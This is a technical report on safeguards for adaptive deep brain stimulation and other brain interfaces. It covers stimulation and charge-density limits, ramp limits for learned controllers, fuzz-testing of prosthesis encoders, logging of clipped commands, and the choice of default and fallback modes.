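# Keeping the user of a brain interface in control of its AI: safeguard designs and how well they hold

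## Who controls what in a brain interface with an algorithm

A brain interface passes signals between a brain and a machine through electrodes, which are small metal contacts on or in the brain. Some interfaces write to the brain. The main example in this report is deep brain stimulation (DBS), a treatment mostly for Parkinson's disease, in which implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses to a deep brain region and change how the tissue there behaves. Other interfaces only read brain signals, which software called a decoder translates into text, speech or movement commands for a person who cannot speak or move.

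This difference affects how well the user can stay in control. If a faulty decoder produces a sentence the user never intended, the user can still recognize the mistake. A faulty stimulator may be harder to notice because it acts on the brain, which the user needs to detect the fault.

Some implants now both stimulate the brain and record from it. In the Percept, a DBS implant made by the US company Medtronic, the same electrodes do both, and software can adjust the stimulation based on the recording, according to the American Parkinson Disease Association's *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*. More than 40,000 people had a Percept by early 2025, according to a company release cited in NeuroNews' *Medtronic earns US FDA approval of "world's first" adaptive DBS system*. Many of them don't use the algorithm, which is only for Parkinson's disease.

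### Electrodes, pulses and dose

A surgeon places a lead, a thin wire ending in several electrodes, in the subthalamic nucleus or the internal globus pallidus, two small brain structures that help control movement. An extension wire connects the lead to the neurostimulator, a battery-powered pulse generator, usually in the chest. Two external controllers communicate with the neurostimulator. The clinician configures the treatment with the clinician programmer. The patient programmer, a handheld controller with an app, lets the patient check stimulation and change it within limits the clinician has set.

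Three numbers describe the pulses, and Hassell (2025) defines them simply: the rate is the number of pulses per second, the pulse width is how long each one lasts, and the amplitude is its intensity. Modern implants mostly express amplitude in milliamperes (mA). Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, fold these numbers into a wider idea of dose, which has three parts:

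- amplitude, the peak intensity of the stimulation
- waveform and timing, which cover pulse width, rate, and when stimulation starts and stops
- location, meaning the size, shape and placement of the electrodes that deliver the energy

A good first test of how much power an algorithm has over a patient is which parts of the dose it can change, because two devices that deliver the same dose to the same tissue affect the body in the same way. The Percept algorithm changes only amplitude. The RNS System, an epilepsy implant from NeuroPace, instead automates timing, sending short bursts of stimulation when it detects a pattern that suggests a seizure.

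### Continuous and adaptive stimulation

In continuous stimulation, also called open-loop, the settings stay fixed until a person changes them. But the patient's needs change as medication wears off or as they fall asleep and wake, so a setting that suits ten in the morning may be too strong at noon or too weak at four. Patients can adjust the settings by hand, but not while asleep.

In adaptive, or closed-loop, stimulation, an algorithm changes the settings in response to a measurement called the control signal. Percept's control signal is based on the strength of rhythms between 8 and 30 Hz in the local field potential, which is the combined electrical activity of the cells around the electrode. Most of that range is the beta band, roughly 13 to 30 Hz. Beta power tends to be high when a person with Parkinson's is slow and stiff, and to drop when drugs or stimulation take effect.

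The signal is tiny, about a millionth of a volt, and not everyone has a usable one. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues found a usable signal in 57 of the 68 main participants in ADAPT-PD, Medtronic's trial of adaptive stimulation (*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, 2024). Some of the trial's physicians had checked for a signal before enrolling participants, so the share among ordinary patients could be lower.

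### The rule inside the Percept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Percept's adaptive feature on February 20, 2025. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) describes two modes.

In single threshold mode, the clinician sets one threshold for the control signal. The implant raises the stimulation amplitude when the signal is above the threshold and lowers it when the signal is below. The algorithm can only adjust the amplitude between a lower and an upper stimulation limit. In ADAPT-PD, the amplitude took 250 milliseconds to move from one limit to the other.

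In dual threshold mode, the implant raises the amplitude when the signal is above the upper threshold, lowers it when the signal is below the lower one, and holds it constant in between. The changes are slow, by default 2.5 minutes up and 5 minutes down in the trial, and a single adjustment often covers only part of the range. Stanslaski and colleagues explain that dual threshold mode is slow because it is meant to follow medication as it takes hold and wears off, while the faster mode is meant to shorten bursts of beta activity that last more than half a second.

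The stimulation amplitude changes only after the signal has stayed across the threshold for a set waiting time, called the onset duration, so brief fluctuations don't trigger a change. The table lists the ranges in the FDA summary beside values from practice. The practical values for the sensing band, waiting times and ramps come from ADAPT-PD. Those for the stimulation limits come from *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025), in which Busch, Kaplan and colleagues programmed the devices of eight patients in Berlin to use the commercial dual threshold mode.

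| Parameter | Range the clinician can choose from | Values in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing band | 8–30 Hz | A 5 Hz window around the patient's own peak |
| Threshold mode | Single or dual | Either, depending on the patient |
| Lower and upper signal thresholds | 0.55–400 μVrms each (equal in single threshold mode) | Different for every patient |
| Lower stimulation limit | 0–25.5 mA | Mean 1.71 mA |
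| Upper stimulation limit | 0–25.5 mA | Mean 2.28 mA |
| Onset duration, single threshold | 0–30 seconds | 200–500 milliseconds |
| Onset duration, dual threshold | 0–6 minutes | 1.2–2 seconds |
| Ramp up and ramp down | 250 milliseconds–30 minutes | 250 milliseconds (single); 2.5 minutes up, 5 minutes down (dual) |

As the rows for the stimulation limits show, the software accepts an upper limit about eleven times the mean that Busch and colleagues used. The clinician has to enter both limits, based on what is safe for that patient, so the algorithm is confined in daily life by two numbers entered at a clinic visit.

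The algorithm can also use a signal from one side of the brain to change stimulation on both. Most patients have a lead on each side. In ADAPT-PD's single threshold mode, when the signal on one side crossed the threshold, stimulation changed on both sides. In dual threshold mode, a clinician can let one side's signal control both sides. Busch and colleagues set up four of their eight patients to sense on one side only, either because the other side's signal was poor or because the electrode that worked best there could not be used for sensing.

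### An invented patient

In an invented example, a patient uses dual threshold mode. Her clinician has set a lower limit of 1.8 mA and an upper limit of 3.2 mA, with a pulse width of 60 microseconds and a rate of 125 Hz. If she pauses the algorithm, stimulation goes to a fixed 2.6 mA.

Her rate is the standard one in the Berlin series. Her amplitudes are higher than the averages there, and her window of 1.4 mA is wider than the widest that Busch and colleagues ended up with, which was 1 mA. A careful clinician might well narrow it, but it is this wide here to make the algorithm's mistakes easy to see in the arithmetic.

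She receives a pulse every 8 milliseconds. The charge in each pulse is current multiplied by duration: 108 nanocoulombs at her lower limit, 156 at the paused level and 192 at the upper limit. Energy grows faster than charge, because it depends on the square of the current:

energy = current² × rate × pulse width × impedance

Impedance is the opposition of the electrode and tissue to the current. If impedance and the pulse settings stay the same, stimulation at her upper limit delivers nearly 3.2 times as much energy as stimulation at her lower limit ((3.2 ÷ 1.8)²).

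Suppose her levodopa, the main Parkinson's drug, wears off at four in the afternoon. Beta power passes the upper threshold, stays there for two seconds, and the amplitude begins to climb from 1.8 mA. If the default ramp covers her whole window, she could be at 3.2 mA in two and a half minutes. She takes her next pill, and as it starts to work, beta power drops between the two thresholds and the amplitude stays where it is. Later, beta power falls below the lower threshold, and the amplitude returns to 1.8 mA over five minutes. The amplitude changes without anyone touching a control, and she may not notice.

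### How much of this is AI

AI controls very little in commercial brain implants so far. Their algorithm is a threshold rule that doesn't learn from one day to the next. Marks and colleagues, several of whom work for makers of these devices, write that the implants now available have no embedded AI, and they compare adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's to a home thermostat. An engineer with the settings and a full record of the signal could work out on paper what the implant should have done at any moment. People have to find suitable settings, which is slow. The Berlin patients needed an average of 7.8 programming visits before they had a satisfactory setup or gave up on one.

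The thermostat comparison is slightly too favorable to Percept, because a thermostat measures what the people in the house care about, the temperature. Percept measures a rhythm that usually accompanies stiffness and slowness, and other things can change the reading. When one of the Berlin patients walked, the measured power rose, mostly because of movement artifacts, and the algorithm increased the stimulation, as its rule specified.

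Learned models are the next step. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, a 2026 feasibility trial, used each patient's recordings to find the brain signals that best tracked the phases of walking. A research implant then applied thresholds to those signals so that stimulation changed within each step. The learning took place outside the body, and the implant still ran a rule that a person could read. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* (2025) comes closer to a learned controller. It used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to predict beta activity in recordings from four patients. A controller that acted on such predictions would be much harder to check by hand. Decoders for speech and movement already rely on learned models.

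Marks and colleagues want designers to prepare for this by keeping the AI in a separate layer from the parts that enforce limits and handle failures. They also think such systems should only assist unless someone has validated them for autonomous control. That seems right, and it is easier to build in now, while the rule is simple.

### Who can set, change, stop and see

With continuous stimulation there is a human in the loop, because a clinician, a nurse or, within narrow bounds, the patient makes every change in dose. Marks and colleagues describe adaptive stimulation as having a human on the loop. The clinician sets the limits and the rules, the device then changes the dose by itself, and people monitor it through logs and alerts. Marks and colleagues argue that the clinical team remains just as responsible, though it may be involved less often. But FDA guidance from 2023, which they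 cite, warns that people in that position tend to stop checking, lose track of what the machine is doing, trust it over their own judgment and forget how to do the work by hand.

"On the loop" also covers people with very different powers. The table below shows who controls what on a Percept. It draws on the FDA summary, the account by Stanslaski and colleagues, and, for the patient's row, Medtronic's *Percept™ PC Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) patient handbook*.

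| | Can set | Can change | Can stop | Can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | None of the algorithm's limits or thresholds | Preset groups of settings, and stimulation level, if the clinician allows it | The algorithm (pause) or all stimulation (off) | Battery levels, current therapy, alerts |
| Clinician | Stimulation limits, thresholds, mode, sensing band, ramps, paused level | Any of these, at a visit | The algorithm or all stimulation | Live signal in the clinic; 10-minute averages for up to 60 days; events the patient has marked |
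| Algorithm | Nothing | Amplitude, between the limits | Nothing, unless the lower limit is zero | Signal power in one narrow band per sensing side |
| Manufacturer | Which modes exist, their defaults and the ranges on offer | Software and firmware, with regulators' approval | Availability of a feature in a given country | Trial recordings, and whatever data clinics or patients send it |

The manufacturer can control whether an algorithm is available to patients. Medtronic built the adaptive algorithm into the Percept from the start but left it disabled. The first model reached the US market in June 2020, so an American with an early implant could have waited more than four years for new software on the clinician's tablet that could turn the algorithm on without surgery. Patients in Japan had been able to use the same feature since 2020.

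The patient's row lists the fewest controls, although the patient is the only person present all day. In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a man who has long promoted the technology describes weeks in which his algorithm kept dropping his stimulation because it lacked a strong enough beta signal. It dropped to the lower limit set at his last clinic visit, a level he considers right for sleep. This is one person's account, but the fault is known. At the first follow-up visit in Berlin, stimulation was stuck at one of its limits in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres, and the clinicians had to reset the thresholds. A patient in this position can feel that something is wrong and pause the algorithm, but he cannot change the threshold that causes the problem, and the Medtronic handbook describes no screen that would show it to him.

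Even the powers in the patient's row depend on the patient's ability to use them. The FDA summary lists a contraindication for patients who cannot properly operate the controller and have no one to help.

Designers have proposed a number of safeguards to shift this balance or keep it from getting worse:

- Stimulation limits bound what the algorithm or the patient can reach, and a hardware limit does the same in the circuit itself, where software cannot lift it.
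- A default mode determines how the device runs when nobody has chosen otherwise, and a fallback mode is the predefined safe state it enters when its algorithm, sensor or power supply fails.
- A pause command lets the patient stop the algorithm's adjustments without turning stimulation off.
- A veto gives the user the power to stop or refuse an action of the device, such as a sentence that a decoder is about to speak.
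- Checks on the veto test whether a user can still exercise it when stimulation may have altered that user's judgment.
- On-device processing keeps the brain signals and the control of stimulation inside the implant, with few outside connections.
- A stimulation log records, with times, what the device sensed, what it delivered, and who or what changed the settings.
- Update control determines who may alter the algorithm after implantation, and with whose consent.

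## Setting stimulation limits the algorithm cannot exceed

The hypothetical patient's algorithm can vary the amplitude only between 1.8 and 3.2 mA, the limits her clinician set. The firmware, the built-in software that runs the pulse generator, has wider limits, and the physical limits of the circuit are wider still. A separate limit restricts how fast the amplitude can change. These limits guard against different harms, and different people can lift them.

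| Layer | What it bounds | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | The voltage that drives the current; steady current through the electrode | Nobody, short of replacing the implant |
| Firmware | The ranges for amplitude, pulse width and rate; forbidden combinations of them | The manufacturer, with regulators' approval |
| Clinician's limits | The lowest and highest amplitude for one patient | The clinician, at a visit |
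| Ramp | How long a change in amplitude takes | The clinician, within the range the firmware offers |

### What the circuit stops

Modern DBS implants control current, raising the voltage until the programmed current flows. The required voltage is the current multiplied by the impedance. At 1,000 ohms, a common round figure for a DBS electrode, the patient's 3.2 mA takes 3.2 volts, and Percept's ceiling of 25.5 mA would take 25.5 volts. An implant's battery supplies only a few volts, so a circuit called a charge pump steps the voltage up. If the programmed current needs more voltage than the pump can supply, the implant delivers less current than programmed, whatever the software commands.

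The available voltage is therefore a hardware limit on current, but a loose one, because the highest possible current rises whenever impedance falls. ManualsLib's *Table 1. Operating values of the Model B35200 Neurostimulator* (2020) gives Percept's ranges for amplitude, pulse width and rate but no maximum voltage, so a clinician cannot use it to calculate a patient's maximum current. Firmware also controls part of the pump's behavior. In September 2023, US regulators approved a firmware change that lowered one Percept model's pump setting for use while stimulation is off.

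Two other features of the circuit protect against current that flows only one way. The first phase of each pulse pushes charge into the tissue, and the second, with opposite polarity, takes the same amount back out, which engineers call charge balancing. If the second phase failed, the patient's 3.2 mA pulses would deliver 0.192 microcoulombs 125 times a second, an average of 24 microamperes in one direction. Voltage would then build up at the contact until it drove irreversible chemical reactions, usually starting with the splitting of water, as *Electrochemical and electrophysiological considerations for clinical high channel count neural interfaces* explains.

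The backup is a blocking capacitor wired in series with the electrode. It lets brief pulses through but stops a steady current, because it charges up until no more can flow. If a transistor gets stuck on and connects the power supply to the lead, the capacitor stops the current without relying on software, and no software update can remove the capacitor.

Neither feature limits the size of a balanced pulse. Both let through a 25 mA pulse with a matching second phase, so the charge per pulse needs a separate limit.

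### How much charge brain tissue tolerates

Engineers usually start from a formula that Shannon published in 1992:

log D = k − log Q

Q is the charge in one phase of a pulse, in microcoulombs (µC). D is the charge density, Q divided by the area of the contact in square centimeters. The logarithms are to base 10. The constant k marks the boundary between stimulation that probably harms tissue and stimulation that probably doesn't. Proposed values lie between 1.5 and 2.0, and 1.85 is the usual choice.

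Rearranging the formula as k = log(D × Q) gives a k for any setting, which can be compared with 1.85. Because k depends on both charge density and total charge, a contact with twice the area can safely carry only about 41% more charge.

In *NeurostimML*, Li, Frederick and colleagues (2024) trace Shannon's formula to experiments on cats in which electrodes of 0.01 to 0.5 cm² lay on the membrane over the cortex. They quote Shannon's description of it as "an initial framework for designing future animal safety studies". For DBS, the FDA approved a simpler upper limit of 30 µC/cm² on contacts of 0.06 cm². The two rules nearly agree for a contact that size, since a k of 1.85 gives a limit of 34 µC/cm².

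*Management of Deep Brain Stimulator Battery Failure* gives the same surface area, 0.06 cm², for the standard Medtronic contact, a cylinder 1.5 mm tall and 1.27 mm wide. The table below applies both rules to the invented patient's settings, then to the highest amplitude Percept's software offers, with pulses of 20 microseconds (the shortest permitted), 60 (hers) and 450 (the longest). The last row shows the current at which the longest pulse reaches FDA's limit.

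| Amplitude | Pulse width | Charge per phase | Charge density | k | Voltage at 1,000 ohms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 mA | 60 µs | 0.19 µC | 3.2 µC/cm² | −0.2 | 3.2 V |
| 25.5 mA | 20 µs | 0.51 µC | 8.5 µC/cm² | 0.6 | 25.5 V |
| 25.5 mA | 60 µs | 1.53 µC | 25.5 µC/cm² | 1.6 | 25.5 V |
| 25.5 mA | 450 µs | 11.5 µC | 191 µC/cm² | 3.3 | 25.5 V |
| 4.0 mA | 450 µs | 1.8 µC | 30 µC/cm² | 1.7 | 4.0 V |

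At her upper limit, the patient receives about a tenth of the permitted charge density. If her pulses stay at 60 microseconds, even 25.5 mA would keep her under the FDA's limit of 30 µC/cm², although the value of Shannon's k at that current falls in the uncertain range. Percept's algorithm changes only amplitude, so it cannot exceed the FDA limit by itself. Part of this protection comes from her fixed pulse width, and an algorithm that could also lengthen the pulse would remove it.

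With 450-microsecond pulses, the same amplitude gives more than six times the permitted density. Limiting the circuit's voltage is a poor way to prevent this. Keeping a 450-microsecond pulse to 30 µC/cm² would require a maximum of 4 volts, which would also prevent a patient from getting 5 mA in short pulses if they needed it. Only a limit on combinations of amplitude and pulse width can block long, strong pulses and still allow short ones of the same strength. Percept has interlocks that block some combinations of settings, but ManualsLib's table doesn't list which.

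An interlock also needs the right contact area. Some newer leads split a ring-shaped contact into segments so that a clinician can steer the current sideways. If all the patient's current went through a segment with a quarter of the area, her charge density would rise from 3.2 to 12.8 µC/cm² with no change in amplitude. The firmware therefore needs a record of which lead the surgeon implanted and which contacts are active.

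### How far to trust the formula

Li and colleagues tested the formula on 385 combinations of settings from 58 studies. Roughly half of the combinations had damaged tissue. The formula classified at most 64% correctly, when guessing would get about half right. With k at 1.85, it classified nearly two thirds of the damaging settings as harmless and wrongly flagged fewer than a tenth of the harmless ones. Adding the 30 µC/cm² rule for large contacts and a separate cap for microelectrodes barely helped. Missing so many damaging settings is a bad result for a rule meant to catch them, although the miss rate for DBS contacts could be quite different because the collection mixes peripheral nerves with brain tissue and tiny electrodes with large ones.

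One likely reason is that the formula describes a single pulse. Li and colleagues used more features, including the waveform, pulse rate and charge delivered per day, to train a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. It correctly classified 88% of 77 held-out settings.

The formula considers only single pulses, so it gives the same result whether the invented patient spends an hour or a year at her upper limit. It therefore leaves out daily charge. At 125 pulses a second, she would receive about 2.1 coulombs a day if her amplitude stayed at 3.2 mA around the clock. In the collection, the median was 0.7 coulombs a day for damaging settings and 0.1 for harmless ones. Some harmless settings reached 7.6, so her figure does not prove that her settings are dangerous.

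*A universal model of electrochemical safety limits in vivo for electrophysiological stimulation* points out that the formula also leaves out pulse width, electrode geometry and contact material. These omissions can make it too strict. In *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode*, a coated electrode that stimulates pressure sensors in the neck caused no tissue damage in living animals at charge densities up to 255 µC/cm². Microelectrodes, however, have damaged tissue at levels the formula permits.

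The original studies also used "damage" to mean injury visible under a microscope in stained tissue. *Spatial Transcriptomics as a Novel Approach to Redefine Electrical Stimulation Safety* argues that stressed cells can still look normal.

The 30 µC/cm² limit is best treated as a maximum that ordinary treatment stays well below. DBS for Parkinson's disease can do this, but a future device with many small contacts might not be able to, and its makers would need to run their own tissue studies.

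### Firmware limits and the clinician's limits

*Benchtop and bedside validation of a low-cost programmable cortical stimulator* describes a research stimulator with a firmware limit on charge density. The stimulator calculates the charge density of every requested setting, and if the result exceeds 30 µC/cm², it and its control screen lock until the operator enters a safer setting. The operator therefore learns that the request was over the limit, which wouldn't happen if the stimulator delivered less without notice.

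Tissue damage is a remote danger for the invented patient, though. At much lower amplitudes, current that spreads into neighboring pathways can cause tingling, slurred speech and poor coordination. *Cortical Brain Computer Interface for Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation* (Herron, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) lists these side effects for stimulation of the thalamus. The amplitude at which they start depends on where the lead ended up in the patient's brain, so the manufacturer cannot set that number in firmware, and a clinician has to find it by raising the amplitude and watching the patient.

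Suppose a clinician means to enter an upper limit of 2.3 mA for a patient and types 23. That is within Percept's range, and at a pulse width of 60 microseconds it gives 23 µC/cm², so a density interlock set at 30 would also allow it. The circuit may or may not have enough voltage to deliver that current. These outer layers protect tissue in general and have no information about this patient, so the software that accepts the limit needs its own check. It could refuse any limit above the highest amplitude the clinician has tested on the patient until someone has tried the higher amplitude in the clinic.

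A clinician can also raise the limit for the wrong reason, because an amplitude that stays at the upper limit all day may look like a sign that the patient needs more stimulation. The Berlin clinicians reset the thresholds instead. Raising the limit would have let a badly tuned algorithm deliver even more current.

### Limits on the speed of change

Two algorithms that stay within the same limits can feel very different to the patient. Herron and colleagues tested this on a 58-year-old man with essential tremor, a disorder that makes the hands shake during movement. He had an experimental Medtronic implant with an extra strip of electrodes over the part of the cortex that controls his hand. A laptop read the signal from the strip and switched stimulation between 0 and 2.4 volts as he moved and rested.

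Before turning that system on, the team repeatedly ramped his stimulation up and down in larger and larger steps and asked him to report anything unpleasant. The steps were 400 milliseconds apart. Steps of 200 millivolts caused mild tingling that didn't bother him, while steps of 1,000 millivolts caused stronger, unpleasant sensations that took him by surprise. The team settled on 800-millivolt steps, which took stimulation from off to on in 1.2 seconds.

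The patient's top amplitude was the same throughout, so an upper limit alone would have permitted all of these ramps. Steps of 800 and 1,000 millivolts both need three updates to cover 2.4 volts, which suggests that the size of each jump bothered him more than the total time. This was one man with a lead in the thalamus, and his comfortable speed can't be applied to anyone else. A clinician could repeat the procedure with any patient in a few minutes.

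Slower ramps delay symptom relief. Even at the speed the team chose, the man's tremor broke through briefly at the start of each movement, before stimulation had risen enough to suppress it. Clinicians face a similar trade-off when they choose between Percept's fast and slow modes.

Percept's software defines a ramp by its duration, so the ramp's speed depends on the size of the amplitude window. If the invented patient used the 250-millisecond ramp from the ADAPT-PD trial across her 1.4 mA window, her stimulation amplitude would change at 5.6 mA per second. If her clinician later doubled the window without changing the ramp duration, the speed would double too. A cap in milliamperes per second would limit the speed even if someone changed the other settings.

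### Limits for a controller that learns

With a threshold rule, a clinician knows in advance every amplitude the algorithm might choose and whether it will raise or lower stimulation. The clinician has no such assurance with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The controller's designers can make dangerous actions rarer by penalizing them in the reward, or make them impossible by excluding them from the action space, the set of actions the controller can choose from.

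*Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues, 2026) used both methods in a simulation of a rat's movement circuits. The reward favored low beta activity and, once that was under control, low energy use. The network could choose settings only within fixed ranges: 0 to 180 pulses a second, pulse widths of 60 to 400 microseconds, and amplitudes of 0 to 250 microamperes. At each decision it could hold each setting or move it up or down by one step, which limited how quickly stimulation could change.

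Separate limits on amplitude and pulse width are safe only if their maximum values are safe together, because the charge per pulse is amplitude multiplied by pulse width. Here the maximums are 250 microamperes and 400 microseconds, which give 0.1 µC per pulse, or less than 2 µC/cm² if delivered through a standard DBS contact. A learned controller with the full ranges of a Percept and no interlock could reach the 191 µC/cm² in the earlier table while keeping every setting within its range. Its designers would have to limit the product of amplitude and pulse width directly.

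Nguyen and colleagues' ranges also start at zero, so their controller can switch stimulation off. In a patient who depends on stimulation, that could be the more likely harm, and only a lower limit above zero prevents it.

*Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Gupta, Carter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a bandit algorithm, which picks repeatedly from a list of options and learns which works best. The algorithm chooses pairs of stimulation rate and amplitude, and in a simulated brain it settled on good pairs in under two minutes. A clinician could review such a list in advance and remove any pair the patient tolerates badly. But an ordinary bandit can switch between any two options in a single decision, and it switches often in the first minutes because it learns by trying them. It would need a separate ramp limit to control how quickly the stimulation at the electrode changes.

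These limits matter more when the controller learns on the patient, because it has to try settings whose effects it can't yet predict. In *Coprocessor Actor Critic*, Pan, Schrum and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of trials by first teaching their controller about arm and hand movement in a simulator. It then had to learn only how stimulation affects movement from the brain, which in their study was a simulated one with stroke damage. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of safety during this second phase, and that using the method on patients would require constraining the stimulation it can choose.

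### Searching for unsafe outputs

Some learned models produce far more numbers than a person could check. A visual prosthesis stimulates the retina or the visual cortex to make a blind person see spots of light. In some designs, a neural network called a stimulus encoder turns each camera image into settings for dozens or hundreds of electrodes. In *Fuzzing the brain*, Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025) built an automatic search for images that make such encoders produce unsafe stimulation, which they defined as breaking any of four constraints.

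| Constraint | Retinal encoders (225 electrodes) | Cortical encoders (60 electrodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Both phases of a pulse must fit into the time before the next pulse | Can fail | Always met, because rate and pulse width are fixed |
| Charge on each electrode | At most 0.628 µC | At most 0.0204 µC |
| Total current across all electrodes at one instant | At most 6 mA | At most 3.6 mA |
| Number of electrodes active at once | At most 100 | At most 30 |

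Two of the four limits apply to the whole array. A stimulation pattern can stay within the charge limit on every electrode and still fail because too many electrodes fire at once, so per-electrode limits aren't enough for a device with many contacts.

The search method comes from software testing, where fuzzing means feeding a program altered inputs until something breaks. The search starts with a few seed images. It picks one, makes ten altered copies by rotating, blurring or brightening it or adding noise, and runs each copy through the encoder. It records every output that breaks a constraint. If a copy also produces encoder behavior new to the search, it joins the seeds for further alteration. The method doesn't require access to the network's internals, so a hospital or regulator could use it on a company's closed model.

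The search's results depend heavily on what counts as new behavior. In one of the two best versions, the program divides each output by its safety limit, so that 0.5 is halfway to the limit and 2 is double it, and sorts the results into bins. An image counts as new if its result lands in an empty bin, which pushes the search toward the limits and past them. The other version sorts the raw settings of each electrode into bins instead. Both versions found more unsafe outputs, and more varied ones, than random images or older methods that track activity inside the network.

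Diversity matters because a raw count of violations is easy to inflate. A search that finds one impossible pulse can produce thousands of near-copies. One baseline did this and scored very high on violations but very low on diversity.

One retinal encoder, trained without safety constraints, produced more than 500,000 impossible pulses and excess charges combined. Retraining with penalties on long pulses or high rates cut the total but sometimes increased other violations. For example, penalizing pulse width reduced charge violations but increased total-current violations. Among the cortical encoders, two variants activated too many electrodes less often than the plain one, but both still had violations. The plain encoder had the lowest validation loss of the three, meaning it reproduced the target images best, so a developer who chose by that score would have picked it.

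The search targets failures, partly by using distorted images, so its count of 500,000 violations is little help in estimating how often a user walking down a street would trigger one. The results still allow fair comparisons between encoders tested in the same way. All the tests were run in simulation, with limits taken from published specifications, and no one has yet repeated them with a physical implant.

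### Why silent clipping hides a bad model

Downing and colleagues write that firmware or hardware currently clips, rescales or drops unsafe stimulation before it reaches the user. This protects the user in the moment, but nobody finds out whether the upstream model was any good.

Suppose the invented patient had a faulty learned controller that commanded 9 mA all afternoon. Her implant would deliver only 3.2 mA, its limit. A working controller that commanded 3.3 mA would produce the same record of delivered stimulation, and both records would look like an afternoon of strong symptoms. Her clinician would have no reason to distrust the faulty controller and might even raise the limit, which would let it deliver more current.

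In a visual prosthesis, clipping can also distort the image. If an encoder sets too high a current on 40 electrodes and the firmware cuts all 40 currents to the same maximum, the stimulation is safe, but the image loses the differences in brightness that the encoder computed for those electrodes.

The implant should still clip commanded values to the set limits, because this is the last safeguard between a faulty model and the brain. But it should also record both the commanded and delivered values and count how often they differ. A threshold rule on a Percept may sit at its upper limit for good reasons, but a learned controller that has supposedly learned the limits and keeps commanding values far beyond them is faulty. The device should stop following such a controller at a predefined point.

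### Harm within the limits

All these limits are set in units of electricity and time. Pan and colleagues list mood changes and cognitive disturbances among the side effects of inappropriate stimulation, and both can occur without tissue damage. The invented patient's clinician chose 3.2 mA after watching her for an hour for tingling and slurred speech. An hour was too short to reveal a change in judgment that took a week to develop, and she might not notice such a change herself.

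## Choosing the default mode and what happens when the algorithm fails

Stimulation limits cap the current a faulty algorithm can deliver, but the implant still needs a mode to run in. Designers must choose a default mode, which applies after implantation and after any restart, and a fallback mode, which takes over when the implant detects a fault. For Parkinson's disease, both modes are usually continuous stimulation, which clinicians know well and which requires no brain signal.

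### The case for a continuous default

The FDA approved DBS for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease in 2002, so clinicians have had decades to learn what continuous stimulation does. Continuous stimulation is also easier to reason about. If a patient feels worse at four in the afternoon, the clinician knows the settings were the same at noon and can look for another cause, such as medication timing.

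Some patients can use only continuous stimulation because they have no usable control signal. Two people in ADAPT-PD passed the first signal check but later left the trial, one because the team could not set up the algorithm and the other because the team could not get an adequate signal.

Even with a good signal, the algorithm needs thresholds, and finding them takes time. Busch and colleagues recorded their patients' beta power at home for several days during continuous stimulation, then set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the daytime values. They had no home recordings for one patient, so they based that patient's thresholds on measurements from the clinic. These thresholds turned out to be too high, and stimulation stayed at the lower limit while the patient still had symptoms.

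In ADAPT-PD, stimulation-related adverse events were also most common during setup. They affected 4 of 85 participants up to the end of the baseline phase on continuous stimulation, 39 of 70 while clinicians set up and adjusted the algorithm, and 17 of 60 in the evaluation phase that followed. This comparison is biased against adaptive stimulation because all participants arrived with continuous settings that already suited them, and the trial counted any complaint that led to reprogramming. Still, the high rate during setup is a good reason not to start a new patient on the algorithm.

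### The case against it

A fixed setting is a compromise between the patient's best and worst hours. If it is too weak, slowness and stiffness return, and if it is too strong, it can cause involuntary movements (dyskinesia).

ADAPT-PD participants kept diaries of their "on" time, when treatment was working, and their "off" time, when symptoms had returned. In dual threshold mode, "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia rose from 12.3 hours a day on continuous stimulation to 13.6, and "off" time fell from 2.8 hours to 1.3. An improvement of one hour is clinically significant, according to FDA's summary. Single threshold mode added 0.6 hours of "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia.

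These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Participants knew when they were on adaptive stimulation, and the diary comparison left out people who had tried a mode and found it unacceptable (8 of 43 for single-threshold mode and 6 of 46 for dual-threshold mode). The definition of success also changed after the trial, so the FDA treated the results as descriptive.

The Berlin results, also unblinded, were similar. Average well-being scores rose from 5.9 to 6.7, and six of the eight patients chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. But dyskinesia became significantly worse in two of the seven who completed programming.

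Continuous stimulation still seems the right default. A default has to be tolerable for a patient whose signal and thresholds nobody knows yet, even if it isn't the best mode for that patient in the long run. Clinicians can turn on the algorithm once they have recordings and can compare the two modes.

### What the standard and the FDA guidance ask for

Two documents set expectations for closed-loop devices. One is the international standard IEC 60601-1-10, part of a series on the safety of medical electrical equipment. Its current text is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020). The other, FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), recommends that manufacturers follow that standard or an equivalent method.

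The guidance uses the standard's definition of a fallback mode, which is the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. FDA wants manufacturers to analyze what could go wrong, including brief and lasting artifacts in the measured signal, inaccurate sensors, and a delivered dose that differs from the one the algorithm set. Artifacts are parts of the recording that come from something other than the brain activity of interest. Manufacturers should also study how patients respond to the treatment and use the results to design safe fallback modes and messages to the user.

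The standard has clauses on usability, alarms, logging and disturbances. Marks and colleagues quote its requirement that the interface communicate the system's current state, mode and intent in a way that matches the operator's understanding. In ADAPT-PD, someone mistakenly reprogrammed a participant's device to continuous stimulation, and it stayed in that mode throughout the phase meant to evaluate the algorithm. A screen that shows the mode only helps if someone looks at it, so a change of mode should also trigger an alert.

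The term "exit criteria" has two meanings, and a specification needs to cover both. In FDA's guidance, it means the information a device gives the user when an automated mode ends. Marks and colleagues use it for the evidence that should make the device leave that mode.

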